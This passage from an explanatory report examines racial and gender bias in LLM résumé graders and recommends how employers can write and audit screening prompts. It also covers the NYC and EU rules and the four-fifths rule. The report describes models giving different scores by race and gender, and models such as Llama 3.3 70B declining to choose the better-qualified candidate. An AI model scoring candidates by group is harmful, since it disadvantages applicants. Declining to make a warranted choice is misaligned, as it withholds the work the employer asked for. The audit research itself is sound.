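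All the LLMs received the same prompt, which listed six job-related criteria, such as relevant skills and seniority, and prohibited judging candidates on protected attributes. The researchers counted a candidate as selected by a model if the candidate's score was at or above that model's median. The table shows selection rates for the largest racial categories, the group GPT-4o selected least often, and women and men.

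| Group | Match Score | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 64.3% | 76.6% | 66.2% |
| Black | 66.3% | 65.9% | 53.7% |
| Hispanic | 66.9% | 71.7% | 46.7% |
| Native American or Alaska Native | 66.9% | 59.3% | 46.2% |
| White | 66.4% | 68.5% | 56.9% |
| Women | 64.2% | 68.4% | 51.8% |
| Men | 59.9% | 68.2% | 55.8% |

Match Score's lowest impact ratio by race was 0.96. Eight of the nine LLMs fell below the four-fifths threshold (0.80) by race, and all nine did for groups defined by both race and gender.

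The low ratios from GPT-4o and Llama come from comparisons with Asian applicants, who had the highest selection rates. GPT-4o selected Black applicants at 0.96 times the rate of White applicants, so its lowest ratio of 0.77 is weak evidence of a Black–White gap. Noise also pushes down the lowest of many ratios, just as it widens the within-candidate range.

The ratios also depend on how many people each model selected. GPT-4o's lowest ratio was 0.77 and Llama's was 0.70, but if scores follow a bell curve, both correspond to a gap of about 0.5 standard deviations between the highest and lowest groups. GPT-4o's ratio is higher mainly because many candidates tied at its median score, so it selected more people.

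The best evidence for Anzenberg and colleagues' argument is that Match Score had smaller racial differences than the LLMs and also predicted employers' decisions better. In pairs of one candidate who reached an interview, offer or hire and one who didn't, Match Score rated the successful candidate higher 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the best LLMs. Large racial differences therefore weren't necessary for accurate predictions. But Eightfold had trained Match Score on earlier hiring data, while the LLMs were given no examples. Match Score would also have had an advantage if recruiters saw its ratings when making their decisions, and the researchers don't say whether they did.

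The software had removed names from the résumés, so the LLMs couldn't have reacted to them. The differences came from the rest of the résumé and could reflect qualifications, clues to background or both. The prompt included no question about culture or agency, so an employer who first measured such differences after adding a fit question might wrongly attribute them to that question.

### Gaps that disappear in a pooled audit

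Bommasani and colleagues studied nearly 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers from 2018 to 2022. In the screening system, made by the company pymetrics, applicants played online games that measured traits such as risk-taking and planning, and a machine-learning model recommended those whose play resembled that of current employees. The system was not an LLM and didn't read résumés, but the study is relevant here because combining results can hide gaps in any system's scores.

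Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. The researchers then examined each position with enough data separately. They counted adverse impact when a group's impact ratio fell below four-fifths and the difference was statistically significant after correcting for the number of positions tested. By this standard, 82 of 772 positions had an adverse impact on Black applicants and 47 of 883 on Asian applicants. More than a quarter of applications from Black applicants went to the affected positions.

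Grouping positions by occupation also hid most of the adverse impact. In business and financial operations, the overall ratio for Black applicants was 0.83, but 14% of positions showed adverse impact.

Opposite gaps can cancel out here as they do across occupations. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), an article by the same researchers, gives the example of a tool that favours Black applicants for warehouse jobs but not for finance jobs. Pooling can also hide a gap that has the same direction in every position, as in this invented example:

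| Position | White applicants | White rate | Black applicants | Black rate | Black rate divided by White rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 400 | 80% | 900 | 60% | 0.75 |
| Finance | 600 | 40% | 100 | 30% | 0.75 |
| Both | 1,000 | 56% | 1,000 | 57% | 1.02 |

Black applicants do worse in both positions, but the pooled rates look equal because most Black applicants apply to the warehouse, where the tool recommends a larger share of applicants.

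Analysing each position separately doesn't explain why a gap exists. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of applicants' ability, and about 60% of applicants hadn't reported their race. The researchers expect the missing data made them undercount adverse impact.

An average can also hide differences in how a model weighs the same evidence for different groups. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) reports that perceived gender and ethnic origin had no significant average effect on an LLM's scores for freelancers. But the model gave women perceived as European slightly more credit than the reference group for charging a lower daily rate. A model that does this could favour women among cheap freelancers and men among expensive ones, with no gap on average. The difference in weighting resembles the shifting criteria in Uhlmann and Cohen's police-chief experiment.

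### From a recommendation to a human decision

Bommasani and colleagues couldn't see what employers did with the recommendations. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, a University of Washington experiment, Wilson, Sim and colleagues tested how people respond to biased recommendations. The 528 participants, recruited online, screened candidates for 16 occupations with simulated AI recommendations.

Each participant read five men's résumés and had four minutes to choose three candidates. Two of the five were White, two were from one other racial group, and these four were similarly qualified. The fifth was clearly unqualified, and the researchers excluded trials in which a participant chose him. In every remaining trial, the participant therefore chose two candidates from one group and one from the other. The table shows how often participants chose two White candidates.

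| AI recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Both groups equally | 49% | 54% |
| White candidates about three quarters of the time | 75% | 70% |
| Only White candidates | 90% | 85% |
| White candidates about a quarter of the time | 25% | 23% |
| Only non-White candidates | 9% | 14% |

Participants closely followed the AI's recommendations, whichever group they favoured. When the AI recommended only non-White candidates for high-status jobs, even participants who considered its recommendations poor were about 45 percentage points less likely to choose mostly White candidates than they were without recommendations.

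Taking an implicit association test first, as in some workplace bias training, appeared to shift some choices by about 13 points, but none of the direct comparisons was statistically significant.

The experiment probably exaggerates how closely recruiters follow AI. The qualified candidates were nearly equal and participants couldn't choose the same number from each group, so the recommendation served as a tie-breaker. Forcing LLMs to choose between similar résumés enlarges small preferences for the same reason. A recruiter who sees a large difference in experience, or who has to justify the decision, might disagree with the AI more often.

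The simulated biases were also much larger than most gaps in name-swap tests. Wilson and colleagues didn't test whether a preference of one or two percentage points would carry over into people's decisions. A recruiter would have difficulty noticing such a small preference, so employers can't rely on human review to correct one that a fit question introduces.

### No published comparison of prompts in use

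No employer, vendor or regulator appears to have published demographic gaps for two versions of a screening prompt applied to the same people. AI Verify Foundation's *Fairly AI x Mind* (2025) describes a suitable test method. Fairly AI, a testing company, tested an LLM tool that scores interview answers. It kept the answers the same, varied the candidate's sex and race, and repeated the runs to allow for noise. The case study gives the pass threshold for impact ratios but not the ratios themselves, and it doesn't compare prompts.

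Other tools let recruiters write the criteria, so a single product can contain thousands of different instructions. One recruiter might require five years of accounting experience while another asks for someone who would suit the team. FairNow's *Bias evaluation for Ashby’s Criteria Evaluation model* (2024) found no evidence of disparate impact in one such tool. An audit that pools all the criteria could easily miss a gap that comes only from questions about fit. If those questions made up 5% of the criteria and produced a 10-point gap, and the rest produced none, the overall gap would be half a point.

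A shared cut-off can also distort the result. BABL AI's *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2024) examined Gem's tool for ranking résumés on recruiters' criteria, and counted how often each group scored above the median for the whole dataset. Suppose candidates for one job typically score 50 because its criteria are strict, while candidates for another typically score 80. With a shared median of 65, most candidates for the first job count as unsuccessful, even if they rank near the top of the recruiter's list. A group that applies more often to the first job will therefore seem to do worse.

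It is unknown how often recruiters ask LLM graders about fit, or whether their wording changes who gets an interview. A vendor could test the wording's effect by rescoring stored applications with and without the fit criterion and comparing the results for each position. Repeating both runs with the names swapped would show whether the names caused any change.

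## Writing and auditing a screening prompt

No published experiment has tested a complete set of prompt-writing advice on an LLM grader. An employer has to combine findings from separate studies, some of them on human raters, and some of the resulting advice has much better support than the rest. The employer also has to audit the finished prompt, because wording that works with one model may fail with another.

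### Writing the prompt

Removing names, honorifics and pronouns before the model reads an application has the strongest support, since a model can't respond to a name it never receives. In the Japanese experiment by Hoffstedde and colleagues, removing them eliminated nearly all of women's advantage, while a reminder to disregard gender had no clear effect. Other parts of a résumé can reveal a person's background, so an employer that removes names still needs an audit.

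Good evidence also supports scoring candidates one at a time on a fixed scale. Bamgbelu and colleagues found standardised gaps below 0.02 when models scored résumés separately, but clear differences between groups when the same models ranked them. Separate scoring can still produce gaps, as the Japanese experiment showed. An employer that has to compare two finalists should allow a tie and run the comparison in both orders.

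The evidence for describing what earns each score is weaker. Quinn's teachers showed a smaller racial gap with a rubric, but the difference was barely distinguishable from chance. Clearer scoring rules brought GPT-4 closer to human raters in the study by Vaishampayan and colleagues, who didn't compare group gaps between prompts. Nobody appears to have tested whether described score levels narrow an LLM grader's gaps. They do make a score easier to check, as in this invented criterion for an accountant:

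| Score | Month-end accounts |
|---|---|
| 1 | The résumé mentions no month-end work |
| 2 | The candidate helped someone else prepare the accounts |
| 3 | The candidate prepared them alone for one department |
| 4 | The candidate prepared them alone for a whole company |
| 5 | The candidate ran the process and supervised other accountants |

Each score level describes something a résumé can contain, because words such as "strong" or "excellent" would leave their meaning up to the model. The prompt also needs a rule for criteria that don't apply, because GPT-4 gave the lowest score to candidates without certifications even when the job required none.

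The prompt should either drop "fit" or define it in this way. If the employer means working with three other departments, the prompt can ask for experience with cross-department projects. The direct evidence for this step is weak. Group differences were larger for fit than for competence or skills in two experiments, but they were tiny in one and had no margins of error in the other. Replacing "fit" with "suitability" made little difference in the audit by Gaebler and colleagues, so a synonym probably won't help. A better reason to define fit is that nobody can check whether a score of 6 is correct when the term is undefined.

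Castleman and colleagues provide some further support for concrete criteria. Models picked the better-qualified of two candidates 85% of the time when the résumés differed in educational credentials, and 81% of the time when they differed in soft skills such as passion or curiosity. The difference is small, and it is in accuracy rather than demographic gaps.

The evidence for leaving out a description of the company's culture is mixed. Karvonen and Marks found much larger gaps when prompts included company text, but all their prompts also contained fairness reminders, and the gaps in *Minimal But Conditional* stayed very small despite culture-fit language. Omitting the description removes little useful information if the criteria already cover what the job requires.

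Nghiem and colleagues recommend extracting facts and judging them in separate steps. They haven't tested this design, and the support for it is indirect. Names changed the evaluative sentences more than the factual ones, and scores were less stable when the grader read only an evaluative sentence. One prompt could copy the relevant lines of a résumé without a name under each criterion, and a second could score those lines. Copying word for word leaves less room for variation than paraphrasing and lets a recruiter check the result. But if the first step misses a qualification, the second can't take it into account. Nghiem and colleagues also warn against auditing only the factual part, where they found little instability.

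### A crossed audit

To find out whether a fit question changes a gap, an auditor can score every résumé with every name under both instructions. This crossed design keeps differences between candidates from affecting the comparison. The procedure has five steps:

1. Start with the full prompt the employer uses, including the job advertisement, company description and answer format. Make two versions that differ only in the instruction, such as "score how well this résumé meets the job requirements" and "score how well this person would fit the role and the team". Ask for one score per prompt.
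2. Score a pool of résumés without names, and select many that fall near the pass mark under either instruction. Add some from the rest of the range.
3. Put the same names on every résumé, with several first names and surnames for each group.
4. Run every combination at least twice, with the same model version and settings. Mix the two instructions in random order, so that a change to the vendor's model can't affect only one of them.
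5. Discard the scores from step 2. A résumé may have landed near the pass mark by chance, and its next score will tend to be further away.

If the employer removes names from résumés, swapping names would test a system the employer doesn't use. The auditor should instead vary the cues that remain, such as activities and affiliations.

For résumé i under instruction c, let g(i, c) be the average score with group A's names minus the average with group B's names, over all runs. The framing effect for that résumé is

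f(i) = g(i, evaluative) − g(i, plain)

and the overall estimate is the average over n résumés:

F = mean of f(i), with standard error s / √n

where s is the standard deviation of f(i). Suppose one résumé averages 6.5 with group A's names and 6.4 with group B's under the plain instruction, and 7.3 and 6.9 under the fit instruction. Its gap rises from 0.1 to 0.4, so f is 0.3. The 95% confidence interval for the overall effect is F ± 1.96 standard errors. Each résumé counts as one observation, however many times the model scored it. Treating every score as independent would make the result look more certain than it is.

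The standard error accounts for variation between résumés but not between names. If the framing effect varies from name to name with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, using four names per group adds an error of √(2 × 0.1² / 4), or 0.07 points. Grading more résumés won't reduce this error, but using 40 names per group would cut it to 0.02 points. The auditor can divide a long list of names among the résumés, as long as each résumé has the same names under both instructions.

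The audit report should include:

- both signed gaps and the framing effect, with confidence intervals and the name of the group that gains
- the average and standard deviation of scores under each instruction
- each group's pass rate, both at the employer's pass mark and when the same share of applicants passes under each instruction
- the within-candidate range and flip rate, alongside the same measures for repeated runs with one name
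- separate results for each type of job, if there are enough résumés.

For the same-name runs, the auditor should use a different name for each résumé and as many runs as there are names. Suppose the average range across names is 0.50 points under the plain instruction and 0.90 under the fit instruction, while the average range across same-name runs is 0.45 and 0.80. The fit instruction has made scores much less stable, but the difference between the two ranges has grown only from 0.05 to 0.10 points. Most of the instability would then affect candidates whatever their names.

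### How many résumés the audit needs

An audit with 80% power has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a given size, if the effect exists. For a test at the 5% level, the number of résumés is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d² = 7.84 × s² / d²

where s is again the standard deviation of f(i) and d is the smallest framing effect the auditor wants to detect. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. If s is 1.0, detecting an effect of 0.1 points takes 7.84 × 1 / 0.01 = 784 résumés. Detecting half that effect takes four times as many.

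| Standard deviation of f(i) | Résumés to detect 0.1 points | Résumés to detect 0.05 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 196 | 784 |
| 1.0 | 784 | 3,136 |
| 2.0 | 3,136 | 12,544 |

The employer can estimate s from a pilot with perhaps 50 résumés. To choose d, it can calculate how a difference in points would change pass rates. For example, if scores have a standard deviation of 1 point and the pass mark is in the middle of the distribution, a framing effect of 0.1 points changes the difference in pass rates by about 4 percentage points.

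Scoring each résumé more times can reduce s. The framing effect for one résumé, f(i), combines four averages, one for each group under each instruction. If single scores have independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, and each average uses m scores, the noise adds 4 × 0.25 / m to the variance of f(i). Raising m from one to four lowers s from 1.0 to 0.5 and the number of résumés needed for the audit from 784 to 196.

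Both designs require 3,136 gradings, so the second needs fewer résumés but just as much computing. It also works this well only if all the variation is noise. If a fit question affects some résumés more than others, extra runs won't remove that variation.

Testing several kinds of job takes more data. An employer that wants to detect a 0.1-point framing effect separately in sales and engineering needs 784 résumés for each. To detect a 0.1-point difference between the sales and engineering effects, it needs 1,568 for each, because both estimates contain error.

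A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that the instruction has no effect. With 784 résumés and s = 1.0, the margin of error is 0.07 points. An estimate of 0.02 would be compatible with a true effect anywhere from −0.05 to +0.09, and the employer would have to decide whether an effect of 0.09 matters.

### Checking that the grader can recognise a better candidate

A small demographic score gap doesn't show that a grader is useful. Castleman and colleagues tested whether nine models could recognise the better of two candidates, a test that most bias audits leave out.

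They took 186 job descriptions and had a model write a résumé that met each job's requirements. They then removed one to three required qualifications to make a weaker version, or added one to three preferred ones to make a stronger version. This gave them pairs in which one candidate had all of the other's qualifications and at least one more. They also made equally qualified pairs by rewording a résumé. The models could choose either candidate or decline to choose.

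The first two columns of the table show how often each model chose the better candidate. The ranges cover résumés written by Claude and by Gemini. The last column shows how often each model correctly declined to choose between equally qualified software engineers.

| Model | One qualification apart | Three qualifications apart | Equal pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 73–81% | 18% |
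| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% | 96% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74–82% | 96–99% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73–84% | 95–99% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 98% | 99% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50–59% | 86–97% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% | 95% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 66–73% | 91–95% | 90% |

Llama 3.3 70B looks excellent when candidates are equally qualified, but it failed to pick the better candidate at least half the time when the two differed by one qualification. It declined to choose in 94% of its errors. Refusals also made up most of the errors in every other model except Llama 3.1 8B, which usually picked the weaker candidate when it was wrong. An employer could catch the refusals by sending undecided cases to a recruiter, but this would require more human work.

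Rewording the prompt changed how often the models made a choice. Rephrasing it by hand lowered the share of correct choices by 6 percentage points on average, but in Gemma 3 12B the share fell from 96% to 69%. Gemma also declined to choose in 89% of equal pairs, up from 37%. An auditor who tested only equal pairs would have called the new wording a large improvement and missed the drop in correct choices.

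Demographic preferences appeared mainly when candidates were equally qualified. When an award or professional association revealed the candidates' race and gender, the models wrongly preferred a White man in 14% of cases, compared with an average of 24% for the other groups. When one candidate was better, the models' mistakes favoured each group at similar rates. GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups when it had to choose. These results are another reason to include candidates near the cut-off in an audit.

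The test is easier than real screening, where applicants usually have different strengths and neither has all of the other's qualifications. The better résumé was also probably longer in most pairs, so a model that just picked the longer one would have scored well. Accuracy fell by a further 9 points on average when the researchers started from software engineers' real résumés. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

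An employer can add a similar check to a crossed audit by deleting one required qualification from each of 200 résumés and scoring both versions under both instructions. The employer then counts how often the complete version scores higher, ties or scores lower. If a fit question halves the demographic gap but the complete version scores higher only 60% of the time instead of 90%, the gap may have shrunk only because the scores contain less information.

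### New York City's audit rule

New York City's Local Law 144 covers automated tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment in hiring and promotion. An LLM score is covered if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgment. Employers must get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of it, and notify candidates.

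*Bias Audit*, a section of the Rules of the City of New York, sets out the required calculations. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor finds the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants, then divides it by the highest group's share. The auditor does this for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The rule sets no minimum ratio. In one of its hypothetical examples, a "culture fit" score has a ratio of 0.82 for women compared with men and 0.58 for White applicants compared with Hispanic applicants.

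Comparing selection rates with a cutoff at the median score can be misleading if the employer advances only a few people. Suppose two equally large groups have bell-shaped scores whose averages differ by 0.2 standard deviations. The ratio of the lower-scoring group's selection rate to the higher-scoring group's is 0.85 if everyone above the median advances, but about 0.70 if only the top tenth of applicants do.

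The rule doesn't mention changes to a prompt. Under its wording, an employer could add a fit question the day after an audit and wait up to a year for the next one. LexBlog notes that audits generally use data from the tool's past use, so the next audit could combine applicants from before and after the change. The audit also couldn't detect scores that change with a candidate's name but favour no group overall, because it compares group rates and never changes the name on a résumé.

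DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a December 2025 audit in which the State Comptroller called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective". The city agency had reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. In a test of the city's hotline, 75% of calls about AI hiring tools never reached the agency. The agency agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Penalties under the law can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

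### The four-fifths rule

Under the American four-fifths rule, a group's selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate is usually a sign of adverse impact. In this invented example, an employer adds a fit question to its prompt in July:

| Period | White applicants passing | Black applicants passing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June, plain instruction | 200 of 400 (50%) | 180 of 400 (45%) | 0.90 |
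| July–December, fit instruction | 200 of 400 (50%) | 152 of 400 (38%) | 0.76 |
| Whole year | 400 of 800 (50%) | 332 of 800 (41.5%) | 0.83 |

The ratio falls below 0.80 after the change, but the full-year figure stays above 0.80. Separate figures for each half-year would show the drop, but not that the fit question caused it. The gap grew by 7 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 10 points, and different people applied in each half-year. A crossed audit could separate the question's effect from the change in applicants.

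Nghiem and colleagues point out that the rule, like the New York audit, compares only group rates, so it also misses instability that doesn't favour any group.

The rule's legal status is changing. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies have used for nearly 50 years. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) plans to rescind them. According to the law firm Ogletree, the agency projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review.

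Title VII would still apply if the guidelines were withdrawn. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) advises employers to keep monitoring their selection rates because liability for disparate impact will remain. That liability could change, since Law360's *Employment Authority* describes a disparate-impact case headed to the Supreme Court that may affect employment law.

### The EU AI Act

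The AI Act's obligations for high-risk recruitment systems don't apply yet. An amendment moved their start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The new date covers systems for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include employment.

The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also affects audits by deployers, the organisations that use an AI system. It extends to them a legal basis for processing sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. An employer that writes its own fit criterion is a deployer, and the preamble notes that deployers' actions can introduce bias. Auditors need such data to compare real applicants by ethnicity, but not to run a name-swap test, because they can assign the names themselves.

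Once the obligations apply, providers of high-risk systems will need practices for detecting, preventing and correcting bias that could lead to discrimination. That duty could cover a change to a prompt, but the preamble doesn't specify a test for one. A vendor may also never see the criteria its customers write. If a cue to ethnicity changes individual decisions without favouring any group overall, that might count as bias, but a provider that compares only group averages won't find it.
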